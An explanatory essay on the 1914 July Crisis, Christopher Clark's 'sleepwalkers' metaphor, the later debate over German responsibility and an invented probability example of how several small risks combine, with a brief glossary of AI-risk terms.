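# The sleepwalking metaphor for 1914 and its use in warnings about AI

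## The July Crisis and the argument over who caused it

The July Crisis was the diplomatic crisis that began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and ended in early August with most of Europe's great powers at war. For more than a century, historians have argued about who caused the war. In 2012 the historian Christopher Clark called his account of it *The Sleepwalkers*. The word has since become a common political warning, and some people now use it about artificial intelligence (AI). Calling someone a sleepwalker makes a claim about what that person knew and intended, so this section starts with who made the decisions in 1914 and in what order.

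### The powers and the people

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, and France and Russia had their own alliance. Britain had an "entente", or understanding, with both France and Russia, but no treaty obliged it to fight beside them. The Open University's *The July Crisis* singles this out as important for the last days of peace. Serbia, a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, looked to Russia for protection. Much of the later argument is about who was prepared to risk a general war among the great powers for the sake of a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

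In each capital a handful of men mattered most.

| Capital | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Vienna (Austria-Hungary) | Emperor Franz Joseph; Leopold von Berchtold, foreign minister; Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, chief of the general staff |
| Berlin (Germany) | Kaiser Wilhelm II; Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor; Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff |
| St Petersburg (Russia) | Tsar Nicholas II; Sergei Sazonov, foreign minister |
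| Paris (France) | Raymond Poincaré, president; René Viviani, prime minister; Joseph Joffre, chief of the general staff |
| London (Britain) | H. H. Asquith, prime minister; Sir Edward Grey, foreign secretary; a divided cabinet |
| Belgrade (Serbia) | Nikola Pašić, prime minister |

### Sarajevo and the blank cheque

Austria-Hungary had annexed Bosnia in 1908, and Serbian nationalists wanted it for a greater Serbia. On 28 June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand visited Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital. One conspirator threw a bomb that bounced off his car. Later that morning the motorcade took a wrong turn, and as it reversed, the archduke's car stopped in front of another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, who shot him and his wife Sophie. The assassins had trained in Belgrade and carried weapons from the Serbian state arsenal. Members of the Black Hand, a secret society of Serbian officers, had helped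 them smuggle the weapons into Bosnia. In *The July Crisis*, the historian Annika Mombauer concludes that the Serbian government knew of the plot but did not instigate it.

Conrad wanted to mobilise against Serbia at once. Berchtold agreed that the time had come to settle "the Serbian question" but preferred to begin with demands. Franz Ferdinand had opposed such a war and had clashed with Conrad about it.

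Neither man could act without knowing what Germany would do if Russia stepped in. On 5 July a diplomat, Count Alexander von Hoyos, brought a letter from Franz Joseph to Berlin, and the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, Szögyény-Marich, took it to the Kaiser. According to *The “Blank Check”*, the ambassador's telegram to Vienna that day, Wilhelm would give no definite answer before lunch, because he had to reckon with "a serious complication in Europe" and wanted to consult his chancellor. After lunch he promised full support, even if Austria-Hungary and Russia went to war. He thought Russia was not ready to fight, and he would regret it if Vienna let such a favourable moment pass.

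Bethmann Hollweg confirmed the promise on 6 July. In the telegram reprinted as *Germany Gives Austria a Blank Check*, he told the German ambassador in Vienna that the Kaiser could not interfere in the quarrel with Serbia but would "faithfully stand by" his ally. Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, whatever followed, is known as the blank cheque. *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* (Mulligan, 2015) describes how historians have read it in opposite ways. Some see an attempt to turn a regional crisis into a European war, while others see an attempt to keep the war in the Balkans. Most agree that it was a victory for the war party in Vienna. The promise also rested on the mistaken expectation that Austria-Hungary would strike immediately and present Europe with an accomplished fact.

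### The ultimatum

Austria-Hungary took more than two weeks to make its demands. When its ministers met on 7 July, Berchtold told them that a war with Serbia could lead to one with Russia. They decided to send an ultimatum first, to look reasonable, but to make its terms so harsh that Serbia would almost certainly refuse.

They then waited, because many soldiers were away on harvest leave and because Poincaré and Viviani were about to pay a state visit to St Petersburg, where the French and Russian leaders could have agreed on a joint response. Meanwhile, the governments in Vienna and Berlin sent their main decision-makers on holiday to keep up an impression of calm. Mombauer argues that the other powers played little part in the crisis before 23 July because of this deception.

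At 6 p.m. that day, as the French leaders began their voyage home, the Austrian minister in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum, which gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. The ten demands included the suppression of anti-Austrian propaganda and the dismissal of officers and officials who had taken part in it. The most important demand would have let Austrian officials join a judicial inquiry on Serbian soil. *The month that changed the world* (Martel, 2014), a day-by-day account, records Sazonov's reaction, "You are setting fire to Europe!", and Grey's shock that any state should send another such a document. Grey nevertheless had no interest in the merits of the dispute. He proposed that Britain, Germany, France and Italy, the four powers without a direct stake, mediate.

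The Serbian reply came at 5.58 p.m. on 25 July, two minutes before the deadline. Pašić's government accepted almost everything but refused to let Austrians take part in the inquiry. By 6.30 the Austrian minister and his staff were on a train to the border. Mombauer quotes an instruction to the minister to break off relations however the Serbs reacted, while according to Martel only complete acceptance would have been enough. On either account, Serbia's partial acceptance could not have prevented the break in relations.

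### From a local war to a general war

Grey thought the Serbs had conceded more than he had believed possible. Sazonov offered direct talks with Vienna and told the German ambassador that he saw no problem with seven of the ten demands. On the morning of 28 July the Kaiser read the Serbian reply and decided that "every cause for war" had gone. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and then negotiate, a proposal historians call the "Halt in Belgrade". The same day, his chancellor turned down Grey's proposed conference in favour of the talks in St Petersburg.

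Berchtold had begun to fear that German support was slipping away. According to Martel, this is why he got the emperor to agree that morning to declare war on Serbia, although Conrad had insisted that operations could not begin for two weeks. Berchtold's telegram, *Austria-Hungary's Declaration of War with Serbia, 28 July 1914*, left Vienna at 11.10 a.m. No state had declared war by telegram before. Austrian guns soon began shelling Belgrade.

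From this point, mobilisation determined how fast the crisis moved. Mobilising meant calling up the reservists and moving the army to the frontier, and a government that did it late risked meeting an enemy already in place. Russia had started preparations on 25 July. After the attack on Serbia, the tsar authorised a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only, because he did not want to antagonise Germany. His military advisers told him this would cause chaos and leave the country vulnerable if Germany attacked. On the afternoon of 30 July, Sazonov argued that the Germans were determined to go to war anyway. The tsar gave way, and the decree for general mobilisation went out at 5 p.m.

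Russian leaders maintained that their army could mobilise without fighting, but Germany's deployment plan, the Schlieffen Plan, required its army to defeat France in a short campaign through Belgium before turning east against Russia. In Berlin the chancellor and the army were by now giving Vienna contradictory advice. On 30 July, according to Martel, Bethmann Hollweg insisted that the Austrians negotiate and warned that Germany would not let them drag it into "a world conflagration". Within hours Moltke was pleading with them to mobilise fully against Russia and promising that Germany would follow.

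On 31 July the Russian decree became public. Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilisation, and Germany proclaimed a "state of danger of war", which *31 July 1914* (Rickard, 2007) describes as the first step towards mobilising. Germany then gave Russia twelve hours to suspend its war measures and France eighteen hours to say whether it would remain neutral. Russia did not answer. *On This Day*, which draws on a wartime chronology, puts France's mobilisation order at 3.40 p.m. on 1 August, Germany's at 5 p.m., and Germany's declaration of war on Russia at 7.10 p.m. German officials had drafted that declaration before the ultimatum expired at noon.

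The British cabinet still could not agree. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, wanted to mobilise immediately. Others wanted a public promise to stay out, and Grey threatened to resign if they got it. On 2 August, after hours of debate, ministers agreed only to promise not to let the German fleet use the English Channel against France. Martel notes that several of them were not troubled by Germany's occupation of Luxembourg that morning, but thought they might reconsider if Germany launched a full invasion of Belgium.

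That evening Germany demanded passage through Belgium and gave it twelve hours to reply. Belgium refused. On 3 August Germany declared war on France, alleging French air attacks, and on 4 August its troops crossed the Belgian border. Britain and the other great powers had agreed in 1839 to protect Belgian independence, and King Albert of Belgium appealed to Britain under that agreement, according to History Hit's *How the World Went to War in 1914*. Britain declared war on Germany the same day. Mombauer judges that the invasion gave Grey the argument he needed to win over the waverers in the cabinet and the country. Italy stayed neutral.

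### The verdicts before 2012

The argument over blame began before the fighting. Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the frontier so that no stray patrol could make France look like the aggressor, and every government told its people that the war was defensive.

The victors gave their answer to the question of who caused the war in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. In Article 231, Germany accepted responsibility, for itself and its allies, for the losses caused by a war that their "aggression" had imposed. William Mulligan, in his survey of the debate for the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, traces the article to the American delegation, which wanted to base reparations on law rather than on the right of the victor. The article does not contain the word "guilt". The German foreign minister, Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, introduced it when he denounced the "war guilt clause", and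 so turned a legal and political liability into a question of national honour.

German officials spent the following years trying to undo the clause. The Foreign Office set up a section to do this and published more than forty volumes of diplomatic documents. The editors left out some of the Kaiser's revealing marginal comments and falsified other papers. Rival governments published their own collections. The German and French series both began with documents from the 1870s, which encouraged historians to look for causes in decades of great-power rivalry and made the decisions of July 1914 seem less important.

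By the 1930s a softer view had taken hold, that impersonal forces had caused the war. David Lloyd George, a member of the British cabinet in 1914 and prime minister from 1916, wrote the best-known version in his memoirs, where he said that Europe "slithered over the brink into the boiling cauldron of war". *Guilt or Responsibility?*, Mombauer's review of a hundred years of this debate, quotes the line as the expression of that consensus. The consensus was never unanimous, and the French historian Pierre Renouvin held the German and Austro-Hungarian leaders primarily responsible. The Italian journalist Luigi Albertini, whose detailed study came out during the Second World War, found "recklessness and error" in several capitals but laid the final responsibility on the German military planners.

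The softer view survived in West Germany until the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer attacked it in 1961. The Fischer thesis is that Germany's leaders deliberately brought on war to pursue expansionist aims, and that they had planned for it since the so-called War Council, a meeting of the Kaiser with his military chiefs in December 1912. Fischer traced the motive to domestic politics. In his account, the German elite had blocked constitutional reform and isolated the country by its menacing conduct abroad, and an aggressive war offered a way out of both difficulties.

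Fischer's conservative colleagues, led by Gerhard Ritter, objected that the documents could be read in other ways. The Kaiser's notes in the margins of dispatches, for example, might show a plan for war or merely an impulsive man. Ritter also rejected Fischer's method, arguing that German foreign policy had responded to real isolation abroad rather than to domestic politics. The critics also feared for the standing of the young Federal Republic, and even tried to obstruct Fischer's lecture tour of the United States. Ritter and many of his allies had fought in the war.

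Fischer won much of the argument. Few historians accepted that Germany had planned the war in advance to achieve its aims, but by the 1980s most agreed that it bore a larger share of responsibility than any other great power. Fischer himself had never held Germany solely responsible. Research on Vienna meanwhile showed that Austria-Hungary's leaders had wanted their war with Serbia and were not just following Berlin's wishes. Mombauer describes a far-reaching consensus among leading German historians by the 1990s, which allowed for differences of emphasis. Heinrich August Winkler denied that Germany bore "sole guilt" but allowed it the "main guilt", while Thomas Nipperdey thought Russian mobilisation as decisive as the blank cheque. Mulligan sees the consensus weakening more in the same decades, as specialists on Britain, Russia and the Balkans challenged accounts centred on Germany. By 2011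 Stefan Schmidt had argued that French leaders were ready to risk war in support of Russia, and Sean McMeekin had put the primary blame on St Petersburg, though he persuaded few of his colleagues. Clark's book therefore upset a consensus that was already under revision.

Most historians now prefer to speak of "responsibility" rather than "guilt". Since Brockdorff-Rantzau's protest, "guilt" has implied a moral verdict on a whole nation, and it tends to suggest that only one country was to blame. Several governments can share responsibility unequally, and a historian can assign some to a minister who blundered without calling him a criminal. Renouvin went further and thought that historians should explain events without assigning responsibility at all, but hardly anyone, including Renouvin himself, has managed to do that.

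### Three terms from the AI debate

In warnings about AI, a frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. An AI catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of a great war or worse that AI causes or makes possible, either because people misuse it or because its makers lose control of it. The term also covers human extinction.

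## What Clark meant by sleepwalkers

Clark argues that people in several capitals brought about the war of 1914 together, through decisions that affected one another, and that a historian who looks for one guilty government will misunderstand how it happened. In *Sleepwalkers*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Clark (2014) recalled learning a different view at school in Sydney from a former pupil of Fritz Fischer, who counted off five German provocations on one hand. Germany built a fleet, challenged France in Morocco, backed Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, challenged France in Morocco again, and issued the blank cheque. Clark still accepts all five as true, but argues that they belong in a larger picture in which the other powers were acting too.

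Clark had written a biography of Kaiser Wilhelm II and a long history of Prussia before he published *The Sleepwalkers*. The historian Perry Anderson wrote in the New Left Review in 2024 that no other book had changed public understanding of the war's outbreak so much. He attributes this partly to its range, since Clark worked in languages including French, Russian and Serbo-Croatian and covered Serbia and all the great powers in one volume. The first hundred pages compare Serbia with Austria-Hungary. The next 150 follow the division of Europe into two armed camps, and the rest covers the period from the assassination in Sarajevo to the outbreak of war.

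### How peace became war

Clark asked how peace became war, instead of why the war came about, for a practical reason. Historians had already argued that each of the great powers caused the war, that everyone did, and that no one did. A 1991 survey counted 25,000 books and articles on the subject in English alone.

Clark admits that the two questions can't be fully separated, but he thinks they lead historians to look for different things. A historian who asks why looks for general causes, such as nationalism, imperialism or social Darwinism (the belief that nations, like species, struggle for survival), and finds plenty in the decades before 1914. As these causes accumulate, the war goes from seeming possible to likely, then highly probable, then inevitable. Clark calls this an optical illusion. It makes the statesmen who chose war seem driven by forces beyond their control, when they could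 have chosen otherwise. He told his audience that the war was not a volcanic eruption and did not have to happen.

In an August 2013 essay for the London Review of Books, Clark drew on recent research to suggest that the war may even have been improbable. Nearly all the main powers had more than one potential enemy. Their alliances could restrain them as well as encourage them, because allies could refuse to support a risky venture and had done so several times in the previous decade. Just before the crisis, the British Foreign Office was close to dropping its 1907 agreement with Russia and seeking better relations with Germany.

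If this is right, small changes could have led to a different outcome, and Clark speculates about a few. In a 2013 review for the London Review of Books, the historian Thomas Laqueur picks out three. Someone other than Grey might have been running British foreign policy. The cautious Vladimir Kokovtsov might have remained chairman of Russia's council of ministers, a post he lost before the crisis. Or Austria-Hungary might have attacked Serbia at once, while it still had the sympathy of much of the world.

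Clark also worries that asking "why" soon turns into asking "who". At Gresham he said that the historian then settles on a suspect, draws up a charge sheet and collects evidence against that one state, and so stops looking at how its conduct interacted with everyone else's. Clark thinks Fischer did this to Germany, and that the historians who blame Russia or France have made an equally serious mistake. The mistake is easy to make with the July Crisis because so many documents survive, from so many quarrelling officials, that a selective reader can find support for virtually any view of it.

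### Serbia and the Balkans

Clark opens the book with a chapter on Serbia. Anderson considers this the book's most striking novelty, because earlier writers had so often pushed the country to the margins. Clark starts in 1903, when a group of Serbian officers murdered their king and queen. One of the plotters, Dragutin Dimitrijević, known as Apis, helped found the Black Hand in 1911. In 1913 he became head of intelligence on the Serbian general staff, which put him in a position to arrange for Princip and the others to cross into Bosnia with their weapons. Pašić, the prime minister, was his enemy in domestic politics but shared his goal of a greater Serbia.

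Clark agrees that the Serbian government did not organise the murder. In his account, Pašić had heard about the border crossings and saw that this kind of violence endangered Serbia, but he could not control the network behind it. Officials in Vienna may have seen little difference between a government that sends assassins and one that cannot stop its own officers from sending them. On this reading, Austria-Hungary had a real grievance, and so a reason to act that did not depend on encouragement from Berlin.

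Clark also gives Austria-Hungary more credit than it usually gets. Its economy was among the fastest-growing in Europe, and a larger share of its children went to elementary school than in France or Germany. In NPR's 2013 interview *Stumbling Into World War I, Like 'Sleepwalkers'*, Clark said that the empire's enemies had spun a story that it was about to collapse and that the future belonged to the young Balkan nations. Statesmen then trapped themselves inside such stories. According to Laqueur's summary, neither the Russians nor the French had any interest in seeing Austria-Hungary's evidence against Serbia.

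Clark reads the ultimatum with the same sympathy. He compares it with the terms NATO put to Yugoslavia at Rambouillet in 1999 and finds that the Austrian demands infringed Serbian sovereignty much less. He considers the Serbian reply evasive, though Grey thought it conciliatory. In his account, Pašić and his colleagues were inclined to give way until news of Russia's military measures strengthened their resolve.

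Clark also goes back further, to 1911, when Italy launched an unprovoked attack on the Ottoman provinces that are now Libya. The attack exposed the Ottoman Empire to other opportunists, and the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 followed, in which Serbia roughly doubled its territory. A Serbian diplomat, Miroslav Spalajković, later called the Italian campaign the first aggression, out of which all the others developed. Clark likes the example because the aggressor was Italy, which figures little in arguments about guilt for the war, rather than Germany. It does not fit a story in which one aggressor disturbed a group of contented powers.

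All of this explains why a local war was likely and why Vienna wanted one. But to explain why five great powers joined in, Clark turns to how their governments worked.

### Who spoke for a government

Clark found that contemporaries often could not tell who was making a government's decisions, although historians write that "Russia" decided this or "France" feared that. Diplomats in St Petersburg kept changing their reports about who ran foreign policy, naming the tsar, then the war ministry, then the foreign minister, then the prime minister. While Grey was foreign secretary in London, France had sixteen foreign ministers, two of whom held the post twice. Permanent officials and ambassadors gained influence as a result. Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, wrote to a colleague that he burned instructions he disliked.

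Britain's government was no less divided. Grey had great formal powers, but most of his cabinet colleagues did not support his policy of entente with France, so neither the French nor the Germans could be sure how far to rely on his assurances. In Vienna, Franz Ferdinand had at least argued for caution against the belligerent Conrad, but his assassination ended that opposition.

Confusion inside one government endangered the others, because each had to guess what its rivals would do. Laqueur takes an example from Clark's account of the blank cheque, Germany's promise to support Vienna. German leaders had failed to grasp what Kokovtsov's removal meant and believed that Germany's friends were gaining influence in St Petersburg. Russia had also backed down before Austria-Hungary in 1913. For both reasons, German leaders expected it to back down again. Clark reads their promise as an attempt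 to keep any war local, and he points out that the German army made no plans at that moment for a general war. Critics reply that Berlin knew the risk it was running, and Mombauer sees a tendency among some historians to play down Germany's part in the escalation.

### A shared political culture

At the end of the Gresham lecture, Clark attributed the war to decisions by many actors "who shared a fundamentally similar political culture". He didn't define that culture there, but his other remarks show much of what he meant.

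One element of sleepwalking is the habit of treating one's own moves as forced. *Der Griff nach der Weltmacht* (2013), a Zeit Online interview in which Clark took part, argues that everyone in July 1914 felt driven and believed the enemy was imposing the war on them. Yet they all made decisions that worsened the crisis. In his essay on the recent literature, Clark similarly observes that the statesmen were skilled at telling stories in which war was inevitable because someone else had removed every other option.

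Another is a style of manliness. Clark sees in the leaders of 1914 a "preference for unyielding forcefulness", where an earlier generation had valued flexibility and guile. Laqueur finds only this part of the analysis unconvincing, because troubles with masculinity have accompanied war since Troy. The objection has some force, since something always present cannot explain why war came in the summer of 1914. But Clark claims that ideals of manliness changed between generations, and he would need evidence for that.

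Repeated crises also dulled people's sense of danger. Clark takes this point from the historian Margaret MacMillan, who described the crises before 1914 as a drumbeat. Statesmen muddled through each one, which made it easier to suppose that they would do so again. In May 1914 Sir Arthur Nicolson, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, wrote that he had never seen international affairs so calm. Anderson quotes Clark's phrase for the accompanying change in mood, a "deepening readiness for war", which falls short of wanting war.

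This common outlook supports the verdict in the book's conclusion. Scheinpflug's (2015) review for students of international relations, *The Sleepwalkers*, quotes Clark as conceding the "belligerence and imperialist paranoia" of the Germans and Austrians, while insisting that "the Germans were not the only imperialists". Clark calls the outbreak of war "a tragedy, not a crime". In 1928 the American historian Sidney Fay had already spread responsibility across all the countries involved.

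Norman Frink, a reader of the London Review of Books, accused Clark of slyly minimising the evidence against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Clark replied in October 2013 that he had addressed the case for German guilt directly and offered a "polycentric and interactive account" instead. He noted that although Germany declared war on Russia first, Russia had by then been moving troops and equipment towards the German front for a week, and had been the first great power to order general mobilisation. But he added that this was no reason to blame the Russians. If so many people share responsibility for the decisions that led to war, he wrote, then perhaps "blame" is an unhelpful category.

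Clark thus holds the leaders responsible for their choices and declines to rank them by blame. The evidence of a shared culture helps to justify holding them all responsible, because it shows that men in every capital were capable of gambling with a general war. It gives weaker support for declining to rank them, because people with similar outlooks can still act very differently in the same crisis, and some may take much larger gambles than others.

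### Three readings of one word

On the last page of the book, Clark likens the leaders of 1914 to sleepwalkers, "watchful but unseeing", caught up in their dreams and blind to "the reality of the horror" that their decisions would soon cause. Readers have interpreted "blind" in at least three ways, which differ on what the leaders failed to see.

The simplest reading of the metaphor is that the actors did not know what they were doing. This reading comes naturally to anyone who has seen only the book's title, since a real sleepwalker is unconscious and nobody holds him responsible for where he goes. Reviewers and broadcasters encouraged it. Nigel Jones wrote in his Spectator review, *Let's not be beastly to the Germans*, that Europe had "stumbled" into the abyss, and NPR used the same verb in its headline.

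Clark rejects this reading. In an interview for the International Peace Institute, *Are We Sleepwalking Towards War?*, Kemp and Meduna (2014) asked him whether today's leaders were sleepwalking too. He began by saying that the leaders of 1914 had not acted unconsciously, "as the analogy might suggest", and that it would be a mistake to clear them of responsibility or guilt. He said the war was not an accident, and specifically rejected Lloyd George's line about nations slithering over the brink, which goes on to claim that they did so without any trace of apprehension or dismay.

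The book supports the correction. In it, Clark calls his story "saturated with agency" and writes of the "watchful calculated steps" by which the leaders approached war. Laqueur uses that phrase to criticize the title, arguing that people who take watchful, calculated steps are not sleepwalking. If the word means unawareness, he is plainly right, since the book describes careful scheming over some 600 pages.

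On a second reading, the actors knew they risked disaster but did not grasp how large it would be. The book's closing sentence fits this reading best, because it describes the sleepwalkers as blind to "the reality of the horror". Clark made much the same point on American radio, saying he thought none of the civilian leaders responsible wanted war, and certainly not the one that lasted until 1918.

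Clark affirms this reading, though he offers little evidence for it on the book's last page. He cites a March 1913 article in *Le Figaro* that praised the terrible power of French weapons and called the army's medical services marvellous. Laqueur dismisses this as a gesture. He agrees that people before 1914 found it easier to imagine away the horrors of war than people did in the nuclear age, but he asks why such alert people missed the evidence in front of them, and he does not think "sleepwalking" explains it.

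Clark gives a better example in his essay for the London Review of Books, again taken from MacMillan. Many people predicted before 1914 what machine-guns and high explosives would do, and Russian machine-gunners had already killed Japanese infantry in large numbers in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. But Japan won that war, and most military experts concluded that an army should press the attack harder and accept more casualties. They knew the facts but drew a comforting lesson from them, which is a different failing from ignoring them.

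Clark's 2014 clarification relies mainly on a third reading, in which the leaders did not see how their choices would interact. He told Kemp and Meduna that they made rational decisions, intelligent within their own "subjective logic", but with only a limited awareness of the larger consequences. The joint outcome was irrational, and no single leader had brought it about. The book's conclusion describes the setting as one of "rapid-fire interactions among heavily armed autonomous power-centers" that faced different threats and had little trust in one another or knowledge of one another's plans. The earlier chapters prepare this reading with their accounts of quarrelling ministries and misread signals.

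Clark used the word more loosely in conversation than his definition allows. In a March 2014 interview, as Russia was taking Crimea from Ukraine, he called Vladimir Putin the only sleepwalker on the stage, apparently meaning the only leader prepared to escalate. But his conclusion depended on interaction between powers. He said a general escalation was highly improbable with only one such actor, because it takes two to tango, and in 1914 five powers had been eager to dance.

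### Five small risks

An invented example illustrates blindness to interaction. Suppose that each of five governments can choose a cautious policy or a firm one. The firm policy promises some gain but carries a 10% chance of starting a general war. Each government thinks the gain is worth a 10% risk but would refuse any risk above 20%, so all five choose the firm policy. Suppose also that the risks are independent, meaning that whether one policy leads to war doesn't affect whether another does.

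Peace then lasts only if all five gambles succeed. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.9^5, which is about 59%. The chance of general war is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or about 41%.

None of the five chose a 41% risk of war, and all of them would have refused it. Each knew that its own policy carried a 10% risk, and each may have known exactly how terrible the war would be. But each mistook the risk from its own policy for the total risk.

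Correcting the mistake might not be enough to prevent war. If one government corrects it and holds back while the other four carry on, the chance of war falls only to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. That government has given up its gain and still faces a risk it would never have accepted. All five would prefer that everyone held back, but no government can bring that about alone. Clark noticed something similar in the euro crisis, which was under way as he finished the book. He told NPR that every European leader feared a collapse of the currency, but that this shared fear was not enough to make them work together, which reminded him of 1914. The euro leaders saw the danger but lacked a way to cooperate, a problem that the image of a sleepwalker does not describe.

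The 41% figure assumes that the risks are independent, so it is not an estimate for 1914, when governments responded to each other. Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia prompted Russia to mobilise, Russian mobilisation prompted Germany's, and the German war plan then brought in France and Belgium. If each firm decision makes the next one more dangerous, so that the five risks are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the chance of war rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7), or about 68%. Clark described this mechanism to Kemp and Meduna as mutually reinforcing threats and contingency plans. The powers armed and mobilised against the worst case, and "by preparing for the worst, they helped to make the worst happen".

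Dependence can also lower the total risk. Vienna and Berlin were largely betting on the same event, that Russia would stay out, so their bets would tend to win or lose together. If all five governments in the example had relied solely on one event with a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of war would have been just 10%. Both effects were at work in 1914, and arithmetic can't show which was larger. Clark's narrative suggests that the responses mattered more as July went on. But by then the later actors could also see what the earlier ones had done, so it is harder to say they were blind to it.

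The example also gives every government the same risk of causing war, but the risks don't have to be equal. If one of the five ran a risk of 30% and the other four ran a risk of 3% each, again independently, the chance of war would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.97^4), or about 38%. That is close to the original 41%, although one government now accounts for most of it.

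## The case that Germany's leaders took the risk knowingly

Many of Clark's critics think that Germany's government, acting together with Austria-Hungary's, ran a much larger risk than the others in 1914, and that its leaders knew what they were risking. The critics disagree about whether those leaders wanted a general war or only accepted the chance of one.

The historians who made this case were arguing against a very popular book. The German edition of *The Sleepwalkers* came out in September 2013 and had sold about 200,000 copies by the following April. Mombauer cites a January 2014 poll in which only 19% of Germans thought their country bore the main responsibility for the war, while 58% blamed every nation that took part.

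### The critics

The most serious accusation came from John Röhl, a biographer of Kaiser Wilhelm II, who said that Clark had simply left out the evidence that Germany intended to bring about war. Röhl (2015) compared Fischer's discoveries to Galileo's observation of the moons of Jupiter, and asked what justified historians in setting aside the archival evidence behind the Fischer thesis. In *The Great War Revisted or the Last Gasp of the 'Old Hats'?*, Coutinho (2015) replies that Röhl was himself ignoring what Clark and others had found about France and Russia.

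Röhl's account of 1914 is close to Fischer's. In a short statement for the BBC's *World War One*, which collected the views of ten historians, he attributed the war to a "conspiracy" between the governments in Berlin and Vienna. He thought that some twenty men around the Kaiser decided in the spring of 1914 to take "the leap into the dark". If he meant spring literally, they decided before the assassination in Sarajevo.

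Mombauer is more generous to Clark and claims less about Germany. She calls his book groundbreaking and accepts that it shows there were warmongers in every European capital. But she observes that it leaves out much of the evidence of Germany's scheming before the war. She thinks the German leaders would have looked worse if Clark had given them the same attention he gave the French, Russians and Serbs. In her statement for the BBC, she wrote that Austria-Hungary wanted a war against Serbia, that Germany encouraged it, and that both governments were willing to risk a European war.

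Her review also reports the view of another German historian, Gerd Krumeich, who complained that Clark "defended the Germans and the Austrians too much". He describes their policy as a *vabanque* game, a gambler's term for staking everything on one play. In his view, they used the murder to free Austria-Hungary from Serbian pressure and to test whether Russia was ready and willing to fight. Unlike Fischer, he thinks they acted out of fear of the future rather than a desire for world power.

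Michael Epkenhans wants historians to give up the word "sleepwalkers", along with "war guilt", because the statesmen "knew exactly what they were doing or not doing". He includes Poincaré, Sazonov and Grey as well as Bethmann Hollweg and Berchtold, so this objection is not specific to Germany. Clark also rejects the idea that the statesmen were unaware of what they were doing. Epkenhans disagrees with him more directly when he calls the "risk strategy" of the German and Austro-Hungarian governments the key to explaining the catastrophe.

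In *And deliver us from the war guilt*, a review for the weekly *Die Zeit*, Winkler (2014) attacks Clark's idea of a shared political culture. Every country had a war party, he writes, but Germany's was much more powerful than Britain's or France's. He attributes this to Germany's constitution, under which the chancellor answered to the Kaiser and not to parliament, and the Kaiser could give military orders without a minister's signature. When the generals pressed for war in July 1914, no civilian institution was strong enough to stop them.

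Schuker (2015), in *Old wine in new bottles*, adds that Clark is inconsistent about assigning blame. Clark declines to play the "blame game" over 1914, yet he readily blames Russia for its war with Japan in 1904–05 and Italy for its attack on Libya in 1911. He needs a reason for treating 1914 differently.

Clark answers some of this criticism by conceding that German and Austrian belligerence "rightly absorbed the attention" of Fischer, while arguing that there is a smoking gun "in the hands of every major character". This is a fair answer to anyone who accuses him of declaring Germany innocent, but a weaker one to Mombauer, because readers need the German evidence he leaves out to compare Germany's conduct with that of France or Russia. Pöhlmann (2015), in a survey of German books for the centenary, thinks Clark's overall account is sound, though his use of sources is sometimes selective.

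### Planned war and calculated risk

A government can knowingly cause a general war by planning it, which means wanting the war and acting to bring it about. It can also do so by taking a calculated risk, which means accepting a serious chance of general war to get something else, such as a quick Austrian victory over Serbia.

One way to distinguish a planned general war from a calculated risk is to ask how Berlin would have reacted if Russia had backed down. Leaders who had planned the war would have been disappointed to lose their opportunity, while leaders taking a calculated risk would have been delighted that it had succeeded.

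In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debated whether Germany's leaders knowingly risked war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, since this might be its last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. The historian Marc Trachtenberg checked the documents Fischer had cited and found that several did not support his claims. Stephen Schuker thought that Trachtenberg exaggerated the errors and that most of Fischer's readings were still convincing.

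### The "war council" of December 1912

Supporters of the Fischer thesis begin their case during the First Balkan War, nineteen months before Sarajevo. According to *War postponed* (Röhl, 2014), the Kaiser believed on 21 November 1912 that a continental war was imminent. He ordered his ambassadors to find out whether France would join Russia at once and which side Britain would take.

London's answer came in December, when Lord Haldane, a British minister, told the German ambassador that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. On Sunday 8 December the Kaiser called in the leaders of the navy and Moltke, the chief of the general staff. Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, described the meeting in his diary. According to Müller, in *The "War Council" (December 1912)*, the Kaiser said that Austria-Hungary had to deal firmly with the Serbs, and that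 Germany could not avoid war if Russia supported them. Moltke said, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." He also wanted the press to prepare the public for a war against Russia.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, replied that the navy would prefer to wait a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would get worse in the meantime. Müller recorded no agreed date and concluded that the meeting had "almost no results". Moltke's answer and Müller's record count against the view, expressed in Röhl's chapter title, *War postponed*, that the meeting set a timetable for war in June 1914, eighteen months later.

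He complained that Moltke wanted war soon but had not gone on to conclude that Germany should send Russia or France an ultimatum that would start a war and leave them with the blame. The complaint shows that at least one senior officer close to the Kaiser was already thinking about provoking a war while making Germany look like the victim, and that he did not think the meeting had decided to do so.

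Bethmann Hollweg was not at the meeting. Fischer claimed that the chancellor soon adapted to its mood, urged the Kaiser to follow an "energetic pro-war policy", and saw the need to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. For the last claim, Fischer cited a memorandum of 14 December. Trachtenberg looked it up and found Bethmann Hollweg telling the army and navy ministers that their proposals for more armaments seemed at first glance "entirely unfeasible". The chancellor also told them not to go behind his back by making commitments to the Kaiser, and not to promote their plans in the press.

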